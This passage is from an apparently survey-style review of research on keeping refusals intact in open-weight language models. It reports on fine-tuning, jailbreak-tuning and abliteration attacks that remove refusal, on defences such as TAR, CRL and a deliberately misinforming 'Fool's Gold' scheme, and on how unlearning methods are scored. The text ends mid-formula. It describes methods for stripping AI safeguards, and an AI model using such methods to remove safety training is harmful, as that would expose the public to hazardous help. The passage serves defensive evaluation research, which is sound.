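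Filtering seems to work for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies. In other studies, filtering out toxic or otherwise harmful text sometimes made models less robust to hostile prompts, even after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a scientific fact comes from a small number of documents, whereas a model can be rude or compliant without any precise knowledge. Filtering would be better at removing a fact, such as the temperature for tarvolin, than a general willingness to help with crimes.

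Filtering gave little protection when the prompt contained the missing information. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions about summaries of biology papers and gave the models the relevant summary with each question. The filtered models answered well, much like the unfiltered one. Circuit breaking made it harder for a model to use the summary, and adding circuit breaking to a filtered model also improved resistance to several other attacks. But no combination of methods withstood hostile fine-tuning followed by questions with the summary supplied.

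O'Brien and colleagues argue that this matters less when the passage is easy to find, because a person with a search engine could read it without the model's help. That is true of a single fact such as a temperature, but the argument is weaker for a long procedure, which the model might explain or adapt to the materials at hand. They also see a possible benefit for models whose parameters stay private, since a provider could connect a filtered model to a database of sensitive biology for trusted users and withhold the database from everyone else.

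## Whether refusal survives changes to the model

Filtering training data keeps hazardous information out of a model, but a model that has already learned such information is safe to release only as long as it refuses to share it. Anyone who has the parameters can try to remove that refusal by training or editing the model. Researchers therefore test safety-removal methods and defences against each other, and each score depends on both. A defence can look strong because the attack was weak or because the defence itself damaged the model.

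Developers of defences have mostly chosen their own attacks and measures, so their results are hard to compare. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) applied the same attacks and measures to 21 open-weight models from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral families, ranging from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Five are versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to which other researchers had added a defence.

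### Searching for the worst case

TamperBench covers nine kinds of tampering. Two fine-tune the model on harmless text, as a company might when adapting it to its own use. Six fine-tune it on harmful examples, and three of these attacks, called jailbreak-tuning, combine the examples with wording typical of jailbreaks. The ninth alters the model's internal representations while it answers, without changing its parameters.

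How well an attack works depends on its settings. For each combination of model and fine-tuning attack, Hossain and colleagues tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that left the model reasonably intact:

$$H^{*}=\max_{c\,:\,U(c)\,\geq\,0.9\,U_0} H(c)$$

Here $c$ is one choice of settings, and $H(c)$ is the StrongREJECT score of the tampered model. $U(c)$ is its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, and $U_0$ is the accuracy before tampering. For example, a model that starts at 45% may fall no lower than 40.5%.

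The results for Qwen3-8B show why the limit is necessary. When Hossain and colleagues dropped it and took the highest harmfulness score, fine-tuning on harmful examples cut the model's MMLU-Pro accuracy from 59% to 18%. StrongREJECT doesn't check facts, so a model can score well on it after losing most of its knowledge, even though it would then be of little use to an attacker. The size of the limit also matters. Allowing a 20% loss instead of 10% raised the harmfulness scores, especially for two of the smaller Qwen3 models.

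The search probably underestimates what a determined attacker could do. It looked for the most harmful settings, and the researchers applied the utility limit only when choosing among the finished trials. A search that considered utility from the start might have found more harmful settings within the limit.

The limit is also less precise than it looks. Hossain and colleagues used 560 MMLU-Pro questions, so an accuracy of 45% has a margin of error of about four percentage points, almost as much as the permitted loss. Comparing answers to the same questions before and after tampering reduces the error, but some settings will still have passed or failed by chance.

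MMLU-Pro scores track several other abilities fairly well. When they fell by at least 10%, scores on tests of instruction following, conversation, mathematics and coding each fell by at least 10% in 79% to 89% of cases. But changes in MMLU-Pro scores were unrelated to changes in scores on LAB-Bench, a test of biology research skills. Staying within the limit is therefore weak evidence that a tampered model could still help with laboratory work.

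All 21 models failed the test, with worst-case harmfulness above 0.74, and between 0.86 and 0.90 for the undefended models with seven or eight billion parameters. One form of jailbreak-tuning was the most harmful attack on 14 of the models, with an average score of 0.84. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmful examples averaged 0.81 or 0.82, depending on how many parameters it changed, so the choice among these attacks made little difference. The attack on internal representations did less harm to the larger models, but its low scores may reflect a lack of tuning. Hossain and colleagues ran it with fixed settings because each run took seven to eight times the computing resources of a fine-tuning run.

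A smaller trial suggests that larger models are no better protected. After one kind of harmful fine-tuning, Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93 and Qwen3-32B scored 0.86, compared with 0.83 and 0.81 for their eight-billion-parameter versions. The comparison is rough because the larger models had fewer trials and different harmful examples.

Fine-tuning on harmless text also weakened refusal, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.35 afterwards. This figure comes from the most harmful of the permitted trials, so a company that fine-tunes the model once without harmful intent would probably weaken refusal less.

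### Refusal and ability in one score

Hossain and colleagues published the separate StrongREJECT grades, which show whether a low score after tampering comes from refusals or from worse answers.

They compared base models, which have only learned to continue text, with post-trained models, whose developers have gone on to train them as assistants. In the Qwen3 family, post-training lowered harmfulness after tampering. Qwen3-4B averaged 0.76 across the malicious attacks, and its base version averaged 0.84. The post-trained model refused 15% of requests instead of 9%, and its answers were slightly less specific (4.60 against 4.76 out of 5) and less convincing (4.51 against 4.65). The StrongREJECT formula, applied to these averages, reproduces both scores:

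$$0.85\times\frac{0.900+0.878}{2}\approx 0.76\qquad 0.91\times\frac{0.940+0.913}{2}\approx 0.84$$

If Qwen3-4B had refused only 9% of requests, it would have scored about 0.81. Extra refusals therefore account for roughly three fifths of the gap, and weaker answers for the rest. The two 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 refused almost equally often, and the advantage of post-training came mainly from weaker answers.

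In the Llama 3 family, post-training had the opposite effect. The difference was clearest at one billion parameters, where the post-trained version refused 12% of requests after malicious tampering and the base version refused 20%. The post-trained version's answers were also more specific. At eight billion parameters, both versions refused 10%, and the post-trained one scored very slightly higher because its answers were better. Hossain and colleagues suggest that tampering leaves a model's instruction-following training intact, so the model also follows harmful instructions better.

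Comparing the two families doesn't settle whether post-training makes refusal more durable, because their refusal rates are too close and their answers differ too much in quality. Differences in capability also complicate comparisons between model sizes. After tampering, the base versions of Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-8B refused similar shares of requests (12% and 10%), but the smaller model scored lower for harmfulness (0.76 against 0.84). Ranking them by harmfulness would make the smaller model look more resistant to tampering, when it is mainly less capable.

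### Defences under strong and weak attacks

Two of the five defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, those trained with TAR and CRL, showed some benefit. TAR trains a model against simulated tampering so that its safeguards still work after an attacker fine-tunes it. CRL trains the internal representations of harmful requests to cluster together, which makes it harder for the model to give a detailed answer to any one of them. The table compares both versions with the undefended model. The second judge is a smaller model trained to reproduce StrongREJECT scores.

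| Version | MMLU-Pro before tampering | Worst case | Average over malicious attacks | Same average, second judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | about 45% | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| CRL | about 45% | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| TAR | about 18% | 0.76 | at most 0.62 | 0.41 |

TAR scored 0.62 because it still refused 38% of requests on average after malicious tampering, and a refusal scores 0. TAR lowered the worst case by only 0.12 but the average by at least 0.23. The worst case matters more if an attacker can try every method, while the average better indicates how much searching the attacker has to do.

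TAR also lost the most utility of any version before anyone attacked it. Part of the loss was due to format. In 22% of its answers, the model wrote out an option without the letter the prompt asked for, and the automatic grader marked these wrong. When a language model graded the content instead, the score rose from 18% to 24%. A gap of about 20 points remained, which is consistent with Che and colleagues' finding that TAR resisted tampering but often failed to write fluent text.

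The low starting point may also make TAR look more robust than it is. Ten per cent of 18% is less than two points, or about ten questions, so the utility limit could exclude an attack on TAR for a very small loss. An attack on the undefended model could lose the same number of questions and stay well within the limit.

CRL preserved utility and reduced accidental damage from fine-tuning on harmless text. After such fine-tuning, its average harmfulness was 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model. It made no difference against malicious attacks according to the main judge, and only a small difference according to the second. CRL could still be worth using for a model that many well-meaning people will adapt, as long as nobody relies on it to stop attackers.

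Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to three models, using the settings from the original papers where these worked. Four of the seven, including CRL and Booster, left average harmfulness after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended level on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models. The published TAR model did much better, so a comparison of defences can depend on who applied them.

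Two other defences, CTRL and T-Vaccine, reduced MMLU-Pro accuracy on the Llama models from around 40% to between 7% and 9%, which is below chance. Average harmfulness was still at least 0.70. With CTRL, the model often repeated an example from the prompt instead of answering the question. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data did similar damage, so the cause may be the data or training settings rather than the idea behind the defence.

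Several of these defences were intended for weaker attacks. To test them more fairly, Hossain and colleagues tuned Booster and a variant of TAR against a shorter attack in which only a small share of the training data was harmful. Booster limits how much the model learns from a step of harmful fine-tuning. Under this weaker attack, tuning Booster reduced harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the base version of Llama-3-8B. Tuning the TAR variant reduced it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In five of six cases, the tuned defences also reduced utility less than the untuned ones.

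When the researchers returned to the full-strength attack, harmfulness was at least 0.82 for every tuned and untuned version. Booster's result on Qwen3-8B is still useful to a company that offers fine-tuning as a service. Unlike a developer who publishes the parameters, the company can screen customers' data for harmful examples and limit how long they train.

### What refusal counts miss

Abliteration methods suppress refusal by editing a model's parameters directly, without fine-tuning. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) compared four implementations on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. One of them, which searches for its own settings, left eight models refusing between 2 and 54 of every 100 harmful requests. The model with two refusals was Zephyr-7B, which its developers had trained without explicit attention to safety, so it may have refused few requests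 to begin with.

Young counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot". On 900 other answers from edited models, this method classed 72.2% as non-refusals, while a classifier trained to recognise refusals classed 95.7% as non-refusals. Most of the disagreement came from answers that contained a warning followed by the requested help.

Developers of these edits often track damage with a cheap proxy, the divergence between the original and edited models' predictions for the first token of an answer to a harmless prompt:

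$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_i P(i)\log\frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}$$

$P(i)$ and $Q(i)$ are the probabilities that the original and edited models give to token $i$. The divergence is 0 if these probabilities are the same for every token. The table gives the results for the three models that Young also tested before the edit.

| Model | First-token divergence | Refusals left per 100 | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
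| DeepSeek-7B | 0.043 | 16 | 49.4% → 49.0% | 44.6% → 40.1% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0.248 | 25 | 68.0% → 66.5% | 70.9% → 52.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.317 | 16 | 59.7% → 59.5% | 48.5% → 48.4% |

Mistral-7B had the highest divergence but lost almost no ability. Yi-1.5-9B lost 18.8 points on GSM8K's mathematics problems but only 1.6 on MMLU, so a limit based on MMLU would also have missed the damage. Two other implementations left Yi-1.5-9B's mathematics almost unchanged, but the study's main refusal counts don't cover them, so they may have preserved more ability by removing less refusal. Each result comes from a single run.

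Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, tested a claim that newer models resist such edits better. The study paired an older and a newer release from each of four model families, and added one pair of smaller models. It used direction-based edits, which assume that refusal corresponds to one or a few directions in the model's internal representations, and an optimisation-based edit, which adjusts the parameters to meet a stated objective without that assumption. Young ran 100 trials of each edit and kept the version with the fewest refusal phrases among those with a first-token divergence of at most 0.1.

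A judge model, WildGuard, then assessed the answers to 972 harmful requests that were not used in the search. Each cell in the table gives the share of requests that the older release refused, followed by the share that the newer release refused. The third column averages the results of three direction-based edits.

| Family | Original models | Direction-based edits | Optimisation-based edit |
|---|---|---|---|
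| Qwen | 76.8% → 89.9% | 31.3% → 42.1% | 6.1% → 40.4% |
| Gemma | 88.3% → 89.3% | 61.4% → 66.1% | 26.6% → 0.6% |
| OLMo | 83.2% → 84.1% | 21.5% → 58.3% | 13.3% → 10.8% |
| Mistral Small | 55.7% → 73.6% | 14.5% → 13.2% | 4.9% → 4.2% |

Newer releases were not consistently harder to change. In the Gemma family, the newer model kept slightly more refusal than the older one under one class of edit but lost nearly all of it under the other. Neither class was always more effective. The optimisation-based edit left fewer refusals on all eight models than the direction-based edits did on average, but on five of them the best direction-based edit left even fewer.

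Many of these differences could be due to chance. When Young repeated the search on the two smaller models from a different random starting point, the share of refusals changed by a median of 9.4 percentage points and by as much as 25.2. For the optimisation-based edit, a 14.2-point increase from the older small model to the newer one disappeared in the repeat. Among the unadjusted changes between releases, only the rise for direction-based edits in the OLMo family exceeded the run-to-run variation under both methods of estimating it.

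The results also depended on the choice of requests. The increase for direction-based edits on Gemma came entirely from 200 requests for malicious code, on which refusals rose by 49.3 points, while refusals on the public test sets fell by 6.8 points.

Even the OLMo result reflects a particular search budget rather than a fixed property of the model. Someone else's published edit of the newer OLMo model refused only 0.7% of the requests, compared with 10.8% for Young's best edit, and the model's general ability changed little. An attacker can download such a version, so a high refusal rate after one researcher's search offers little reassurance.

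The later study also allows a closer comparison of refusal phrases with a judge, WildGuard. Across the 42 edited models, searching the first 100 tokens for refusal phrases gave an average refusal rate 0.5 points from WildGuard's. For a single model, however, the two rates differed by 7.0 points on average, in either direction. These differences cancel out in the overall average but can easily reverse the order of two methods. Searching the full answers gave a refusal rate 8.4 points higher than WildGuard's, mainly because of warnings late in long answers.

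Two language-model judges agreed with each other much more than either did with the search for phrases. But the judges may share errors, and no people labelled the answers, so the study can't establish which count is right. An answer that isn't a refusal may still be harmless. A separate classifier found harmful content in only about three quarters of the main study's answers that WildGuard had not marked as refusals.

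First-token divergence again failed to predict lost ability. Its correlation with the change in average benchmark scores was −0.03 across 56 edited models. Young obtained a stronger correlation, −0.48, by measuring how much less probability the edited model assigned to the original model's complete answers to harmless prompts. Measuring the complete answer helps because a model can begin normally and go wrong later.

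One corrected version of a direction-based edit met the divergence limit on the newer Gemma model but lowered the model's scores by 53.0 points on HumanEval, a programming test, and 9.7 points on MMLU-Pro. TamperBench's utility limit would have excluded this edit, because a loss of 9.7 points is more than 10% of any score below 97%.

### When the help is false

A judge that recognises refusals reliably may still be unable to tell whether an answer is correct. *Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) presents a defence built around this weakness. The defence trains the model to behave normally as released but to give fluent, wrong answers once someone has edited its refusal away. It doesn't try to preserve the refusal itself. A model with this defence would refuse to explain how to make tarvolin, but after the edit it would give a full procedure with "forty degrees" in the last step. The defence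 deliberately produces the misinforming model from the earlier hypothetical comparison.

Russinovich tested the defence on chemical and biological requests with eight models. A judge model, GPT-4.1, checked three to seven critical elements in each answer and recorded a fatal flaw if the procedure would fail and a layperson would not know why. Seven models met the criteria Russinovich set in advance. After the edit, between 51% and 90% of their answers had a fatal flaw, 27 to 84 percentage points more than for the same models without the defence.

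Russinovich then used both StrongREJECT and the correctness judge to score answers to 50 StrongREJECT requests close to the defence's subject. Each cell in the table gives the result for the edited model without the defence, then with it. The last column covers only answers with a StrongREJECT score of at least 0.5.

| Model | StrongREJECT score | Fatally flawed among high-scoring answers |
|---|---|---|
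| Gemma-4-31B | 0.98 → 0.80 | 2% → 87% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.79 → 0.74 | 38% → 98% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.78 → 0.89 | 18% → 57% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.89 → 0.72 | 57% → 76% |

An evaluator who saw only the StrongREJECT scores would conclude that the defence achieved almost nothing on Qwen3-14B and made matters worse on Qwen3.5-27B. TamperBench uses StrongREJECT for its main results, so it would probably rank this defence near the bottom. A multiple-choice test of knowledge would miss the effect too, because WMDP accuracy did not fall by more than noise could explain.

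More detailed grading instructions don't necessarily help. FORTRESS, a set of hazardous requests written by experts, has a rubric for each request that lists what a harmful answer would contain. Russinovich made 24 high-scoring answers factually wrong and regraded them. None lost any credit, because the rubrics check whether the content is present, not whether it is true.

GPT-4.1 could often detect false help when it had to check the critical elements, but its numbers are uncertain. An expert who didn't know its verdicts confirmed 85.7% of the fatal flaws it had found, but also found flaws it had missed. A correction based on the expert's labels roughly halved the estimated benefit of the defence. A second OpenAI model confirmed 91.8% of the fatal verdicts and was generally stricter. Russinovich also tried judges from Anthropic's Claude Opus family, but they refused to grade too many of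 the answers, especially the most hazardous ones. There is good evidence that the defence makes answers less reliable, but much weaker evidence of how large the effect is.

A model can give fewer fatally flawed answers without recovering the correct information. Russinovich fine-tuned the edited Qwen3-14B on harmless data to test whether this would undo the defence. The share of fatally flawed answers fell from 83% to 42%, but the share of critical elements stated correctly stayed at about 16%, compared with 52% without the defence. The answers had become vaguer instead of more accurate. Fine-tuning on another model's answers to hazardous requests undid more of the defence, raising the share of correct elements to 38%.

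The defence also looks weaker when the attacker can ask the same question many times. Russinovich combined 64 answers to each of 24 requests and recovered a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of the requests on Qwen3-14B and 62.5% on Qwen3.5-27B. The defence has no effect on ordinary jailbreaks, because they leave the parameters unchanged, and it fails if an undefended copy of the same model is already public.

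False answers can also cause harm. Someone who downloads an edited model without knowing about the defence may act on a false answer stated confidently, and a procedure that fails can be more dangerous than one that works. In an audit of 448 answers, 6.9% of those from defended models might have increased the hazard, compared with 1.3% of the naturally flawed answers from undefended models. A harmfulness score that gave every false answer a zero would not capture this danger.

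## What it means for one method to beat another

Russinovich's defence looks almost useless by StrongREJECT scores and effective by a test of correctness, so whether it beats another defence depends on which score counts. One kind of comparison avoids this choice. Suppose methods $A$ and $B$ have scores $a_1,\dots,a_n$ and $b_1,\dots,b_n$ on the same $n$ metrics, and higher is always better. $A$ *dominates* $B$ if

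$$a_i\geq b_i \text{ for every } i,\qquad a_j>b_j \text{ for at least one } j$$

Anyone who accepts the list of metrics then has reason to prefer $A$, whatever weight they give each metric. The *Pareto set* consists of the methods that no other method dominates. Choosing between two methods in this set usually means accepting a worse result on one metric for a better result on another.

### Eight methods on the same test

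Dorna and colleagues compared eight methods on TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, and gave each method three scores between 0 and 1. The table's forgetting score, which they call memorisation, combines four measures of knowledge, including extraction strength, and is high when the model has forgotten. The privacy score measures how closely the results of four membership inference attacks match those for a retain model. The utility score combines TOFU's own utility measure with a check that the model still writes sensibly about the forgotten authors.

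GradDiff is gradient ascent with a retain loss. IdkNLL is ordinary rejection training, and IdkDPO is the preference-based version. AltPO trains the model to prefer invented answers to the correct one. UNDIAL lowers the probability of the correct words in the model's earlier predictions, then trains the model to imitate the adjusted predictions.

| Method | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Harmonic mean | Harmonic mean without privacy | Arithmetic mean |
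|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| IdkNLL | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| IdkDPO | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
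| Retain model | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.77 |

Dorna and colleagues published all of these figures except the arithmetic means and the retain model's 0.47. Those two exceptions and the comparisons that follow are calculated from the published scores, which are rounded.

SimNPO dominates UNDIAL and IdkNLL because it scores higher on all three measures. AltPO dominates IdkDPO by forgetting more while tying on privacy and utility. That leaves SimNPO, RMU, AltPO, NPO and GradDiff in the Pareto set. The evidence for excluding IdkDPO is weak, since a third decimal place could put it ahead on privacy or utility. *Randomized Antipodal Search Done Right for Data Pareto Improvement of LLM Unlearning* (2026) defines the set more loosely, excluding a method only if another is strictly better on every metric, so IdkDPO would stay in.

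Five undominated methods out of eight may look like evidence of a deep conflict between forgetting, privacy and utility, but chance alone would produce nearly as many. If the three scores were independent random numbers, the expected size of the Pareto set would be

$$\sum_{k=1}^{8}\frac{1}{k}\left(1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1k\right)\approx 4.5$$

and one method would lead on all three scores only once in 64 comparisons. The lack of an overall winner is therefore weak evidence that no method could do well on everything.

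Dominance also becomes rarer as the number of metrics grows. *Geometric-disentangelment Unlearning* (2025) tested an addition to existing unlearning methods in 72 configurations, using four metrics. Each metric improved or stayed the same in 49 to 66 configurations, but the version with the addition dominated the version without it in only 29. If the four results were independent, multiplying their success rates would predict about 27.

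### Combining the scores

To get a full ranking, researchers usually combine the scores into an *aggregate score*. Dorna and colleagues use the harmonic mean:

$$H=\frac{n}{\frac{1}{x_1}+\frac{1}{x_2}+\dots+\frac{1}{x_n}}$$

For SimNPO this gives $3/(3.125+1.587+1)\approx 0.53$, the highest score of the eight. The harmonic mean of $n$ scores cannot exceed $n$ times the lowest score. GradDiff has a privacy score of 0.003, so its aggregate cannot be much above 0.009 even with perfect forgetting and utility, and it comes last.

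When the same models are ranked without the privacy score, GradDiff comes first with 0.87 and SimNPO drops to sixth with 0.49. The four methods with the highest forgetting scores also have the four lowest privacy scores, so removing privacy helps exactly those four. Dorna and colleagues publish both rankings and warn that results can vary greatly with the ranking scheme.

Researchers sometimes leave privacy out of the main comparison. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports privacy scores as a diagnostic and bases its main comparison on forgetting and retained ability. It also concludes that current methods don't give privacy guarantees that hold across random seeds. Privacy matters less for hazardous knowledge, where membership inference is only indirect evidence. For a request to delete personal data, the privacy score may matter more than forgetting or retained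 ability.

The type of mean also affects the ranking. *How not to Lie with a Benchmark* (2021) recalculated language-model leaderboards with geometric and harmonic means instead of the usual arithmetic mean. Dorna and colleagues say they follow the ranking procedure of a 2025 unlearning competition, but the competition's organisers took an arithmetic mean in the final step (Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues, *SemEval-2025 Task 4*, 2025). With an arithmetic mean of the three scores, GradDiff would rise from last place to second, because its forgetting score would make up for its privacy score.

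Weights can have a similar effect. If forgetting $F$ and utility $U$ each have a weight of 1 and privacy $P$ has a weight of $w$, the harmonic mean becomes

$$H_w=\frac{2+w}{\frac{1}{F}+\frac{w}{P}+\frac{1}{U}}$$

SimNPO leads at $w=1$, but RMU overtakes it once $w$ falls below about 0.87. AltPO takes the lead below about 0.08, and GradDiff below about 0.001. NPO can come first if privacy has zero weight and utility has at least eight times the weight of forgetting. Each of the five methods in the Pareto set can therefore win under some choice of weights. UNDIAL and IdkNLL never can, because SimNPO beats them on every score. SimNPO's lead over RMU depends on the weights, unlike its lead over these two methods.

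Another approach is to compare methods in pairs and count the metrics on which each one scores better. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) describes benchmarks this way, treating metrics as voters and models as candidates. In the OpenUnlearning results, GradDiff beats RMU on forgetting and utility, RMU beats IdkNLL on forgetting and privacy, and IdkNLL beats GradDiff on privacy and utility. Majority voting therefore produces a cycle and cannot rank these three methods. SimNPO still comes first overall because it beats each of the other seven methods on at least two scores.

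*Beyond Arrow* relates such problems to a theorem that Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950. No rule for combining rankings can have every desirable property for every possible set of inputs, although it may be possible if the inputs follow certain patterns. One of Arrow's properties is that the order of two candidates shouldn't depend on who else is in the contest. *Randomized Antipodal Search Done Right for Data Pareto Improvement of LLM Unlearning* gives up that property in one of its measures, the distance from each method to an ideal point:

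$$D(v)=\sqrt{(v-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(v-\mu)}$$

Here $v$ contains a method's scores, $\mu$ is the ideal, and $\Sigma$ describes how the scores of all the methods vary together. Adding another method changes $\Sigma$, which can change the order of two methods whose own scores have not changed. The paper therefore recommends the distance only for ranking methods within one set of results.

In some benchmarks the choice of mean hardly matters. *ATLAS* (2026) tests how well 26 models handle long texts and combines three scores for each. Harmonic, arithmetic and geometric means gave almost the same ranking, with no model moving more than three places, probably because models that do well on one long-text task tend to do well on the others. In unlearning, however, a method can get a high forgetting score by damaging the model, which lowers its other scores.

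### How the ideal model would score

The retain model is the ideal result of unlearning on TOFU, but its harmonic mean of forgetting and utility is only

$$\frac{2}{\frac{1}{0.31}+\frac{1}{0.99}}\approx 0.47$$

Six of the eight methods score higher. The published table for this formula lists 0.58 for the retain model, but that score includes privacy.

The retain model's forgetting score is low because even a model that never learned the facts gets some of the wording right. A method can score much above 0.31 only by doing worse than such a model. If the aggregate leaves out the privacy score, a method can therefore raise its aggregate score by over-forgetting, as GradDiff does. The privacy score discourages this because it measures closeness to the retain model, but even with privacy included, the retain model, which is the ideal, gets an aggregate score of only 0.58.

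If forgetting is instead scored by closeness to the retain model's 0.31, SimNPO is best with a difference of 0.01, followed by UNDIAL with 0.04, and GradDiff is last with 0.66. SimNPO also has the highest privacy and utility scores, so it now dominates all seven other methods. Changing one metric's target therefore reduces the Pareto set from five methods to one.

Closeness is the better measure for deleting someone's data, because the resulting model should be indistinguishable from one never trained on that data. It is less clearly the right measure for hazardous knowledge, where a developer may accept a model that does worse on dangerous questions than one that never learned the material, provided it still handles ordinary biology. In that case, the objection to GradDiff would be its loss of utility, not its forgetting score of 0.97.

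### Which version of a method gets ranked

Each row of the table describes one trained model, chosen from many. Dorna and colleagues report allowing 27 trials per method, but the settings they list come to 27 for each of five methods, 24 for SimNPO, and 20 each for GradDiff and IdkNLL. A method with more trials has more chances of a good result, but the difference in trials is probably too small to explain the large gaps in the table.

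From each method's trials, the benchmark selected the version with the best harmonic mean of forgetting and utility. It left out privacy because measuring it requires a retain model, which a developer would not normally have. That reason is sensible, but it means the main ranking compares models on forgetting, utility and privacy after selecting them on only the first two. The selection could have discarded a milder version of GradDiff that forgot less but had a much better privacy score.

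The same selection rule may have helped SimNPO. None of its other settings scored above 0.49 for the balance of forgetting and utility, so the chosen version stayed close to the retain model's level of forgetting, although nobody had selected for that. This limit may partly explain its strong privacy score. Dorna and colleagues have released the trained models, so others can test different selection rules.

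They also chose the versions using the same facts they later used for the ranking. They argue that this is legitimate in unlearning, because the developer knows exactly which data to remove and can check the model against that data before release. Ramakrishna and colleagues ran a competition that kept the two steps separate. Teams developed their methods on public data and submitted code, which the organisers then ran on private forget and retain sets.

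The competition also set a minimum for utility. A seven-billion-parameter model had to score above 0.371 on MMLU, about 75% of its accuracy before unlearning. The table shows the disqualified team SHA256 and the top four teams on the official leaderboard. The task score measures forgetting and retention on the competition's documents, and the membership score is 1 when an attacker can only guess. The harmonic means are calculated from the published scores.

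| Team | Task score | Membership score | MMLU | Arithmetic mean (official) | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHA256 (disqualified) | 0.964 | 0.894 | 0.275 | 0.711 | 0.52 |
| AILS-NTUA | 0.827 | 0.847 | 0.443 | 0.706 | 0.65 |
| ZJUKLAB | 0.944 | 0.048 | 0.471 | 0.487 | 0.12 |
| YNU | 0.834 | 0.139 | 0.436 | 0.470 | 0.28 |
| Mr. Snuffleupagus | 0.387 | 0.256 | 0.485 | 0.376 | 0.35 |

SHA256 had the highest arithmetic mean, but its MMLU score was close to the 25% expected from guessing and fell below the contest's minimum, so AILS-NTUA took first place. Ranking the teams by harmonic mean would have produced the same winner without that minimum. It would also have reversed the order of the next three teams, because ZJUKLAB's membership score was close to zero. None of the five teams dominates another, even though AILS-NTUA won the contest by a wide margin.

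The team's report, *SHA256 at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025), gives the model's MMLU score before unlearning as 0.509 and suggests that the method overfitted the private data, which was about twice the size of the public data. If so, settings that worked during development did too much damage in the final test. A comparison that selects and ranks models on the same data would not reveal this kind of failure.

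For models with one billion parameters, the organisers dropped the minimum MMLU score because the original model already scored close to chance. SHA256 finished second there. The top five teams all had MMLU scores between 0.242 and 0.250, so this measure of utility barely affected their order.

Requiring a utility of at least 0.80 would also change the OpenUnlearning ranking. It would exclude GradDiff, which has 0.79, and AltPO would then lead the ranking that leaves out privacy.

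### Models that also take images

*Open-MMUnlearning* compares ten methods for models that process images as well as text. It scores each method on forgetting, utility, and robustness to model changes, hostile inputs and membership inference. The table shows the six methods in the Pareto set and two reference models. The Pareto set and the harmonic means are calculated from the published scores.

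| Method | Forgetting | Utility | Robustness | Arithmetic mean (published) | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.774 | 0.066 | 0.881 | 0.574 | 0.17 |
| GradDiff | 0.781 | 0.400 | 0.760 | 0.647 | 0.59 |
| UNDIAL | 0.722 | 0.454 | 0.745 | 0.640 | 0.61 |
| MMUnlearner | 0.739 | 0.411 | 0.745 | 0.632 | 0.58 |
| MIP-Editor | 0.717 | 0.451 | 0.773 | 0.647 | 0.61 |
| SMFA | 0.712 | 0.148 | 0.778 | 0.546 | 0.32 |
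| Original model | 0.687 | 0.421 | 0.759 | 0.622 | 0.58 |
| Retain model | 0.696 | 0.444 | 0.776 | 0.638 | 0.60 |

No method leads on all three scores. GradDiff has the best forgetting score, UNDIAL has the best utility, and gradient ascent has the best robustness. MIP-Editor, which edits only the neurons that contribute most to the target answers, does not lead on any of them but ties with GradDiff for the highest arithmetic mean. A harmonic mean would put MIP-Editor first and GradDiff fifth.

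A method can be in the Pareto set and still produce an unusable model. Both gradient ascent and SMFA scored zero on six of seven tests of general ability. Gradient ascent appears robust largely because the damaged model can hardly answer anything, with or without an attack. SMFA is in the set only because it scores 0.005 higher on robustness than MIP-Editor, which beats it on forgetting and has three times its utility.

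The forgetting score has a more basic weakness, since it barely separates the original model, which learned the target facts, from the retain model, which never did (0.687 against 0.696). On one component, the distance from a retain-model reference, the retain model does worse than all ten methods. In the overall ranking, the original model beats three of the ten methods even though it has forgotten nothing. Three methods also beat the retain model, so a method can score higher than the ideal result, as on TOFU.

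Tuning was also less even than in OpenUnlearning. Gradient ascent was tried with three settings and MIP-Editor with 27, so a narrow search may explain some of the damage from gradient ascent. The researchers chose each version by its average of forgetting and utility on the same data they used for the final scores. They warn that the results may therefore be optimistic and that small differences shouldn't be given much weight. The original model and the retain model are only 0.016 apart on the overall score, so UNDIAL's deficit of 0.007 is a poor reason to prefer GradDiff or MIP-Editor.

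## Why the trade-offs arise and whether they are unavoidable

None of the eight methods that Dorna and colleagues compared on TOFU led on all three of forgetting, privacy and utility. Among defences, TAR withstood tampering best but lost the most utility. Such results can't rule out a method that does well on everything.

### From no winner to no possible winner

Let $F(\theta)$, $U(\theta)$ and $R(\theta)$ be the forgetting, utility and robustness of a model with parameters $\theta$, and let $f$, $u$ and $r$ be levels that a developer would accept. If the trade-off is fundamental, then

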